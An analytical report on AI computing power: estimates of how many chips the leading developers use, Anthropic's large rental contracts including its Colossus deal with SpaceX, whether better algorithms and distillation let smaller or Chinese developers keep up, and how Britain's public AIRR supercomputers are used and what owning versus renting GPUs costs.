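Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
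| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI probably had more computing power than Anthropic, but its estimated lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies do not say how they divide chips between AI research and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

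Anthropic's figure rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to understate it. Anthropic's spending suggests an even lower figure. It reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo gave it about 75% as much power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon's Indiana campus alone provided Anthropic with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is plausible.

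If OpenAI had used all of its chips for a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would have taken less than two days. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies, would have needed less than five days. The final training run therefore cannot explain why these companies want so many chips.

### Experiments and customers

Most of the computing power goes into experiments and inference. Before a final training run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training methods, and many of these changes fail. Two hundred tests that each used 1% as much computing power as the final run would together use twice as much as that run. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 excluded its earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final runs.

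Anthropic's spending seems to follow a similar pattern. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its planned stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

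A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost $190 million to $245 million at October 2026 rental prices, or 3% to 4% of the $5.93 billion. Five such runs in six months would have used at most about a fifth of it. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and probably pays less than the market rate on long contracts.

A developer also needs chips to serve a successful model's users. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training. If a developer trained a model on 27 trillion tokens, inference would therefore overtake training in total operations after 81 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users averaging 1,000 tokens a day each would reach that point in 81 days. It would need even more chips than this suggests, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their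 peak speed in inference than in training.

OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between inference and research in 2025. Serving customers also helps pay for research. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from a service that cost $2.4 billion to run. A developer with enough chips for one training run but none for serving customers would have to fund its next model another way.

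A startup that raised $100 million could rent enough H100s at October's rental prices for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To finish in three months, it would need a single cluster of 13,000 to 17,000 GPUs. The run would use all the money, leaving nothing for experiments, staff, serving users or a second attempt if it failed.

### Renting instead of owning

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so a company can train a frontier model without buying chips. But Anthropic's contracts are so large and long that they resemble purchases. This table lists the largest contracts in its October filing, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

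| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, under five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion until 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Several, including Trainium | At least $110 billion until 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
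| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion until 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

An earlier draft of the filing put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion or more. Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of that even if it did not use the chips, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Suppliers can demand these terms because they control something Anthropic cannot easily get elsewhere. In return, Anthropic gets more capacity than any developer could rent by the hour. It can also buy computing power at short notice when demand rises, at a higher price per unit.

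Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power but also compete with it by developing their own AI models. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its draft that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It is now moving from relying entirely on the cloud towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. This suggests that control of the hardware still matters to Anthropic, even though it has done very well without owning it.

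Smaller developers can also rent computing power, but not on the terms Anthropic gets. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Suppliers have less reason to take such a risk on a company that has not yet released a successful model.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre for its Grok models. In May 2026, after xAI had become part of SpaceX, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation three months earlier, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

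The agreement gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs with over 300 megawatts of power. The companies soon extended it to part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, and set the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, further agreements had by October raised the expected payments to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

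Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual price. If the original $1.25 billion had covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would have paid $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $2.74 to $3.53 to rent an H100 that October. The actual price was lower than $5.70 because the payment also covered some of Colossus 2, but the companies have not said how much of it.

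Musk said his company did not need all of its capacity, and SpaceX told investors that it still had enough to train and run its own models, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. SpaceX had bought more chips than it needed, while Anthropic did not have enough to serve its customers. Anthropic said it would use the new capacity for its subscribers, and it doubled some of their usage limits. Because Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, chips added for customers can also free up capacity for research.

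The rental is strong evidence that a developer can use a cluster without owning it, even when the owner is a competitor. It is weaker evidence that newcomers can enter the market by renting, because Anthropic paid more each month than most AI startups will ever raise, and SpaceX had to agree to rent it the chips. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. That is long enough to complete a one-month training run, but a company that lost 300,000 H100-equivalents that quickly might have to limit its customers' usage again.

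### Frontier models from smaller runs

The strongest evidence that chips alone don't decide who can train a frontier model comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable models of their time. On the path Belfield described, a frontier run in 2026 would have taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, though he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

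The 10²⁶ limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. After learning to predict text in pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks such as writing a program and learns from whether it succeeds.

Kaplan's data show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Developers measure pretraining by its "loss", which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, compares OpenAI's models:

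| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining but scored below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. A developer with a modest cluster could therefore gain more from improving an existing model than from pretraining a larger one. But reinforcement learning also needs chips, because the model has to make many attempts at each task.

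Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than that, and that its next large model could take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. A developer would need about 480,000 H100s to finish a run of that size in three months. If Nesov is right, the very largest models are still too large for any public cluster now in use to train.

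Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Another developer with the same number of chips might therefore get a weaker model. McCandlish also wants the rules for large AI developers to apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, because the higher threshold could miss capable models. Isambard-AI could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 54 days.

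### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Researchers disagree about how quickly training becomes more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, estimates that improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. This estimate leaves out the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and the essay counts gains from better data and longer documents separately.

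Progress looks much faster for developers catching up with an existing model. In a discussion of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one estimate implies that the cost of matching a given model falls 16- to 26-fold a year. A commenter agreed that the rate was well above threefold but thought the estimate was too high. Developers may tune newer models to do well on tests, and the test questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

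The difference matters a lot to owners of small clusters. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and someone with 5,400 GPUs tries to match it a year later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed a year later | Time on 5,400 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 412 days |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 179 days |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 days |
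| 26-fold | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 21 days |

DeepSeek's V3 supports a rate near the middle. It took about a sixth as much computing to train as the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, which is an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year. The true rate was probably higher, because V3 was also the better model.

However, a small developer cannot count on these gains, because some methods help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer who could afford only the smaller run might test the method and wrongly decide that it was not worth using.

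Developers also keep their best methods secret. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

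Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. But finding those algorithms also takes chips, both for experiments and, increasingly, for running AI systems that help with the search. A company with a million H100-equivalents can also apply any efficiency gain to its larger cluster. A smaller developer can use published methods to match last year's models more cheaply, but it will struggle to take the lead that way.

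### How Chinese developers keep up

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Their models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI data in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds about two months to that gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

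That gap is small for developers with so few chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing power, it expected this advantage to give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

The institute then estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months of that 13-month lead through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The remaining gap is close to the measured one. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage add about 3.25 months each. Distillation would then help as much as two doublings, or having four times as many chips.

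The close match does not prove that distillation is the reason, because Chinese laboratories could have made up the same 6.5 months by using their chips more efficiently, or by doing both. The estimate relies partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk considers such evidence useful but scarce.

Anthropic has released evidence that some distillation took place. In February 2026 it reported that Chinese companies had collected Claude's answers in 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. ChinaTalk describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, aimed mainly at software engineering and long tasks. These figures suggest that the companies found the answers valuable, but they don't measure how much weaker the companies' models would have been without them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals' success as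 copying.

Efficiency probably doesn't explain the whole difference. American laboratories can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and they can adopt any method that a Chinese laboratory publishes. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese researchers have made important advances in efficiency but argues that American researchers have made many more. A laboratory that is behind the leaders can also save money without copying a model's answers, either by reading about methods that have already worked or by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less.

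New restrictions may help settle the argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have reduced the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, and US rules since November 2026 have limited the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. If the gap grows after distillation becomes harder but before the rental limits take effect, copying was probably important. If it stays at seven months under both restrictions, Chinese laboratories are probably better at using their own chips than the institute assumed. The test will be imperfect because distillers may find ways around the safeguards and both changes are coming at about the same time.

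Chinese laboratories show that a developer can stay close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' computing power. But they depend in part on the leaders, because they learn from the leaders' models and can copy their methods after the leaders have paid for the experiments.

### Do large orders leave fewer chips for others?

The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world's working capacity if new chips take three months to install, or 51% if they take six. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably below half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and tools for images, biology or robotics.

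This leaves a great deal of computing power outside the leading laboratories, but a newcomer cannot simply take it over. Other customers already have contracts for much of it, and the chips are in many places. A developer that needs 20,000 GPUs in one cluster cannot use spare GPUs scattered across a hundred data centres instead.

The leaders' share may also grow quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

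A large order can exclude other buyers in the short term, because factories can make only so many chips in a quarter. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices by May 2026. The Colossus 1 rental moved existing chips from one developer to another and added no new capacity.

Over several years, large orders can also increase supply. When Anthropic promises to pay Google and Amazon for a decade whether or not it uses their chips, the two companies can build data centres with much less risk. Nvidia reported that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud companies. Those cloud companies bought chips partly because OpenAI had promised to use them.

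The figures for 2025 fit this more hopeful account. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fastest-growing laboratories, together increased their use from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million during the year. Chip designers' cumulative sales roughly tripled, to 20 million. Subtracting the two companies' use leaves about 17 million for everyone else, up from about 6 million.

But this comparison cannot show how many chips the others would have had without OpenAI and Anthropic. "Everyone else" includes Google and Meta, so university groups and small startups could have fallen behind even while the group's total grew. The figures also end before the 2026 shortage.

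Tracking individual orders would give better evidence. If a supplier opened a new memory or packaging line because a large customer had paid in advance, and smaller buyers' waiting times did not change, the order probably added supply. If their waiting times grew while the factory's output stayed the same, the order probably delayed their deliveries. Researchers would need delivery dates for customers of different sizes, which chip suppliers do not routinely publish.

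Chip rental prices provide less direct evidence. They fell after TSMC expanded its packaging lines following the 2023 shortage, even though the largest companies kept buying more chips. If they fall again when new memory factories open, the 2026 shortage will look like a lag in supply. If they stay high because the leading laboratories have already reserved the new output, smaller developers will have a stronger case that large orders are keeping them out.

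Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could provide another test in 2027. If Anthropic ended it with 90 days' notice, hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents would become available without any new chips being made. Smaller developers might then rent some of this capacity at lower prices, which would suggest that Anthropic's demand had been excluding them. If another large laboratory took the whole site within weeks, smaller developers would be no better off.

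## What has publicly funded compute been used for, and who still lacks it?

Few academic researchers try to train frontier models. They mostly study or adapt existing models, and a typical project uses about four GPUs. In November 2026, a British government evaluation called AIRR's first stage a success and found that it had enough capacity for its users. But by then startups had asked for more GPU time than Isambard-AI, AIRR's largest machine, can supply in a year.

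### The evaluation of AIRR

The government hired London Economics, a consultancy, in February 2025 to assess whether AIRR was meeting its aims. According to Contracts Finder, these included better public access to computing, more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce and safer AI. The £265,000 contract was due to end in March 2026, eight months after Isambard-AI's formal launch. By then, the consultancy could study how the government had set up the service and who was using it, but many projects on the new machine would not have had time to produce results.

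Universities were the heaviest users. Salmon reports that 43 of them ran 414 projects. London Economics surveyed users from universities, companies and public bodies. About two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought its benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. London Economics also found that AIRR had improved the skills of the people who run the machines and made it easier for universities and companies to work together.

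One group used Dawn, the Cambridge machine, to develop AI tools for personalised cancer vaccines. The tools identify which parts of a patient's tumour the immune system should attack. Other groups used Dawn to study the changing environment. The UK government said in January 2026 that Dawn had supported more than 350 projects. If that count and the evaluation's cover the same work, most AIRR projects ran on Dawn, the smaller of its two machines, but the Dawn count may include projects from outside AIRR. Neither count measures how much computing each project used, so a two-day test and a model that took months to train may each count as one project.

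A survey of users leaves out the people AIRR turned away and those who never applied because they lacked the skills to use a supercomputer. It also cannot show how many of the innovations would have happened anyway on a university's own cluster or a rented one, which the users themselves may not know. Users also have an interest in keeping a free service. "Innovation" can mean anything from a new drug candidate to a slightly faster program.

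Comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly lost would give better evidence. If reviewers score proposals out of 100 and accept those that reach 70, projects that scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally good. If the projects that scored 71 later published more papers or released more products, the computing time would be the most likely reason. This method only works when computing time is scarce, because otherwise reviewers have no reason to reject good projects. Time on AIRR now seems to be getting scarce enough.

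### Requests for more GPU time

London Economics warned that demand was already beginning to look "constrained by system capacity". Much of the new demand comes from startups that apply through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. They submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're Doubling Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs can provide at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year and must also serve universities and public bodies.

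The average application was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 38 GPUs for a year. Some startups probably asked for more than they needed, since the time is free and they might expect to receive only part of what they requested. Sovereign AI doubled the GPU time available to startups in June 2026. The machines had not been expanded, so the extra hours must have come from unused capacity or from other users' share, unless the fund was counting on new systems such as Zenith.

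UKRI's *AI open access call* offers researchers up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the supercomputer's yearly capacity. Each project can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, to use over six or twelve months. The smallest award would keep about six GPUs busy for a year, and the largest would keep 320 busy for six months. UKRI could support 160 projects of the smallest size but only five of the largest. Academic projects need a leader at lecturer level or above, so a doctoral student has to find a senior colleague to apply.

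Demand was higher relative to capacity on an older UKRI system. In evidence published with the Compute Roadmap, DSIT (2025) stated that UKRI's AI GPU cluster had been 350% oversubscribed the year before. Taken literally, this means applicants requested four and a half hours of computing time for every hour available. AIRR could still have had enough capacity in its first months, because a new machine takes time to attract users. The government also influences demand by deciding who may apply and how widely to advertise.

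Some valuable projects need only a little more computing power than they have. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built RETFound, a model that detects disease in images of the retina, using 8 to 16 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs for a month. According to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), they had to shrink the images from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, which removed more than 98% of the pixels and could have hidden small signs of disease. They also processed fewer images at a time, so training took longer.

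RETFound needed at most 11,520 A100-hours, or about 3,700 H100-hours. All of Isambard-AI's GPUs together could do that much arithmetic in less than an hour. But the team also had to keep the patients' scans in secure storage. A hospital group that cannot move its data to Bristol, where Isambard-AI is located, does not benefit from free access to the supercomputer.

### Technopolis's forecast for Britain

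Another government-commissioned study, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimated Britain's demand for AI computing. Salmon gives its figures as 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion a year by 2031. An H100 running constantly provides 8,760 hours a year, so present demand equals the output of 3.8 million to 4.6 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025 to train their models and serve customers worldwide.

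These numbers can be checked against estimates of electricity use. McKinsey estimated for DSIT that AI computing for Britain needed 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 and could need 13.6 gigawatts by 2035 if demand grew quickly. Meeting the present demand that Technopolis estimated would take at least 3.1 gigawatts if every chip were a GB200, and at least 5.5 if every chip were an H100. Growth since 2024 might explain a rise from 1.8 gigawatts to 3.1, but probably not to 5.5.

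The 2031 forecast is much harder to believe. It is equivalent to about 126 million H100s. Providing that much computing power with chips as efficient as the GB200 would take about 104 gigawatts, roughly three times Britain's average electricity demand for all purposes. To meet the forecast within McKinsey's 13.6 gigawatts, chips would have to do nearly eight times as much work per watt as a GB200. British users could rely on data centres abroad for part of it, as they do now when they use ChatGPT, but somebody would still have to build them.

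Technopolis also estimates that national programmes such as AIRR meet about 15% of Britain's current demand for advanced computing. The 15% is probably a share of the computing that people reported in Technopolis's survey. It cannot be a share of the 33 billion hours, which cover the whole economy, because that would be about 5 billion hours, more than a hundred times what Isambard-AI can provide. Combining the two figures would greatly overstate the role of public machines.

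The survey's design makes such problems likely. In their questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, Technopolis and London Economics asked for one response from each organisation or research group, so one reply could describe a laboratory with five people and another a company with thousands. They needed other information to turn these answers into a national total, and a small mistake about who the respondents represented could change that total by billions of hours.

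Organisations also chose whether to take part. The *Call for input* from techUK, a technology trade association, for example, invited anyone who used advanced computing for AI or expected to. Technopolis acknowledges that its recruitment probably overrepresented existing users of national facilities. Public machines may therefore meet well below 15% of demand.

Almost half of the survey's respondents use a local or private cluster, and companies rely heavily on commercial clouds. National facilities supply just under a third of academic use, so a shortage at those facilities would hurt universities much more than companies.

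Technopolis also counted references to AI in five years of research publications. Arts and humanities had the fastest growth, at more than 200%, and Technopolis concludes that future demand will come from many disciplines. That may be true of the number of users, but references to AI don't measure how much compute each user needs. A historian who uses a chatbot to transcribe letters may mention AI as often as a chemist who trains a model on thousands of GPUs. Fast growth can also start from a very low level. These new users may need training and a simple way to run existing models more than a large share of a supercomputer.

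In its work for DSIT, McKinsey also forecasts a shift towards running models, with inference rising from 16% of British AI computing in 2023 to between 57% and 71% by 2035. Public-sector demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn, mainly because of healthcare and complex modelling. AIRR is also due to grow twentyfold by 2030, but it serves researchers and startups, while McKinsey's figure includes hospitals that would run AI tools for patients every day. Even if AIRR meets its target, much of this demand could still go unmet.

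### Apertus and A.X K1

A few public programmes have supported the training of large general-purpose models. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of a model trained on a public machine. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 GH200 chips, using up to 4,096 at a time.

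SK Telecom trained the model A.X K1 on its own GPUs for the South Korean government's foundation-model competition. The government helped entrants obtain training data and supplied GPUs to some of the other teams. A.X K1 is therefore evidence of what a public competition can encourage, but not of what can be done with the government's GPUs.

The table estimates how much computing each model took, using the formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

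| | Apertus (largest version) | A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 519 billion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 33 billion |
| Training tokens | About 15 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Training computation | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compared with Grok 4 | About 1/80 | About 1/250 |
| Chips | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Up to 1,536 H200s |
| Who provided the chips | A public supercomputing centre | SK Telecom |

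A.X K1 has more than seven times as many parameters as Apertus but took about a third as much computation to train, because it uses 6% of its parameters for each token. Both models used well under the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4. A.X K1 used 2% of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below.

SK Telecom's run lasted about 73 days. If all 1,536 GPUs worked throughout, they provided 2.7 million GPU-hours and averaged about 20% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, half the 40% that a well-run training job might reach. The true rate may have been higher, because 1,536 was the maximum number of GPUs. UKRI's largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would just cover a run of this size at 40% of peak, but only about half of one at 20%. A team with little experience of training large models might therefore use up its GPU-hours before finishing, even with an award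 that looked big enough.

Apertus's developers cared more about openness than about matching the best commercial models. They published the training data and methods along with the finished model, so other researchers can trace something the model does back to the text it learned from. This isn't possible with most open-weight models from companies, which usually keep their training data secret. Apertus's training data includes text in more than 1,000 languages, among them Swiss German and Romansh. Isambard-AI could repeat the whole Apertus training run in about five weeks at 40% of its peak speed, but nobody else could use the machine during that time.

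### How many GPUs academic researchers use

Few academics need a run of that size. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024 and identified 5,889 about foundation models. The study used the language model GPT-4o mini to extract the number and type of GPUs from each paper. It also surveyed 229 authors about 312 papers.

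The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. About 49% of the papers dealt with running models and 36% with adapting or analysing trained ones. Only 13% studied pretraining, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

The median project in the survey lasted 123 days. Renting four H100s for that long would cost $32,000 to $42,000 at October 2026 prices, more than a British doctoral student's minimum stipend for a year. Buying them would cost up to £144,000, based on DSIT's quoted price of £36,000 each. A well-funded laboratory can afford this, especially if several projects share the GPUs, but a small department that has never had an AI grant may not be able to.

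Hao and colleagues found that researchers at institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations. The connection was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for total computing speed. In industry, speed was also more closely related to the number of papers.

These results do not prove that more GPUs lead to better research. A famous laboratory attracts strong students, large grants and many readers, and it may also own more GPUs because of its earlier success. The finding that papers using more computing power were more likely to be accepted is weaker still, because the sample included only 613 rejected or withdrawn papers. All came from one conference, so they provide little evidence about rejections at the other seven.

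Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. In the surveyed group, authors gave a number for 288 papers, but GPT-4o mini found one in only 116. Among authors with both a published and a self-reported number, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their paper indicated, often for experiments they left out. The true median may therefore be higher than four.

A median of four is weak evidence that academics have little need for large public clusters, because researchers choose questions that they can answer with the chips they have. Conference papers also don't show which projects researchers abandoned or never considered. If academics had free access to 1,000 GPUs, more of them might study pretraining. A fall in the number of students and researchers leaving for industry would also suggest that a lack of computing power had been holding them back.

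Britain should get better evidence from the first National AI in Research survey, which RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes. The survey covers many disciplines and career stages and includes questions about what helps researchers use AI and what prevents them. Unlike the AIRR evaluation, it can include people who have never used a public supercomputer. It will be most useful for understanding access if it separates a lack of GPUs from a lack of skills, suitable data or money for commercial AI services.

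### Safety research and donated computing

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. *Future of compute review*, a submission to a British government review, argued that they should be among the first academics to get more computing power, because the groups with access to large-scale computing determine which interests shape AI development. If only AI companies can run large experiments, independent researchers can't check the companies' conclusions about safety.

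Companies now also offer some of this access. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing for British research. At that month's H100 rental prices, that would buy 71 million to 91 million GPU-hours, or one and a half to two years of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Researchers would get less if Nvidia valued the time above the market rate. If Nvidia spread the hours over five years, they would equal 30% to 38% of Isambard-AI's capacity each year.

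OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to models instead of chips. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that they will provide up to £200 million in credits and access for Britain's new biosecurity programme, which also has £165 million of public money. The credits will probably cost the companies much less than £200 million. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on computing for paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the cost would be about £30 million. The credits could still be worth close to the full amount to researchers who would otherwise have paid the normal price.

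Donated access creates a conflict of interest when researchers use it to test the donor's models. The company could withdraw access after an embarrassing result, or learn from the researchers' requests what they planned to test next. The AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, received another £120 million in the same Budget. Public money lets the institute pay its own staff and buy equipment, but it still needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

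### Work that needs GPUs and work that needs access to models

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help someone design a weapon can send it questions over the internet. The model runs on the developer's chips, so the evaluator needs only an account, money to pay for queries, and experts who can judge the answers. More publicly funded GPUs would make little difference to this kind of test.

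Researchers who want to see what happens inside a model need its weights and enough memory to hold them. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the largest Apertus model needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. A.X K1 needs 519 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on one server with eight H100s. A university can afford these experiments much more easily than training either model.

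Changing a model takes more memory. A common way of retraining all its parameters needs about 16 bytes for each one, because the chips must also store the planned adjustments and a record of earlier ones. Apertus would need 1,120 gigabytes, or two servers with eight H100s each. Cheaper methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, which can make the job feasible again for a typical academic group.

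| Work | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Testing how a closed model behaves | An account or credits, and sometimes special permission |
| Studying the inside of an open-weight model | From two to eight H100s for the models above |
| Retraining all of a 70-billion-parameter model | About 16 H100s |
| Building a specialised model such as RETFound | A few GPUs for weeks, with secure storage for patient data |
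| Training a general model such as Apertus | Thousands of GPUs for one or two months |

Public GPUs are most useful for the last four kinds of work. They cannot help a researcher look inside a closed frontier model, because its developer keeps the weights secret. Researchers can study an open model instead, but their findings may not apply to a commercial system that took 100 times as much compute to train.

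## Should a government buy, rent or subsidise GPUs?

A chemistry department that needs four GPUs for four months has little reason to get them the same way as a spy agency that needs thousands on a secret network. Buying tends to be cheapest when users keep a machine busy for years, and renting when the need is short or hard to predict. At October 2026 rental prices, a government could save money by buying GPUs even if they sat idle 40% of the time. But cost isn't the only consideration, and some of the best arguments for public computing support paying for GPU time without owning the GPUs.

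### What an hour on an owned GPU costs

The cost depends on how much of the time somebody is using the chip:

cost of an hour of use = (purchase price ÷ hours of service life + hourly running cost) ÷ share of hours used

Suppose a government pays $40,000 for each installed GPU, keeps it for four years and spends $0.50 an hour on electricity, staff and repairs. Four years contain 35,040 hours, so the purchase costs $1.14 an hour and the total is $1.64. If the GPU is in use 80% of the time, each hour of use costs $2.05. At 40%, it costs $4.10, because the government spends the same amount for half as many hours of use.

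The running cost is in line with an estimate quoted in IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU prices*, which puts a rack of 72 GB300s at $240,000 to $410,000 a year, or $0.38 to $0.65 per GPU per hour.

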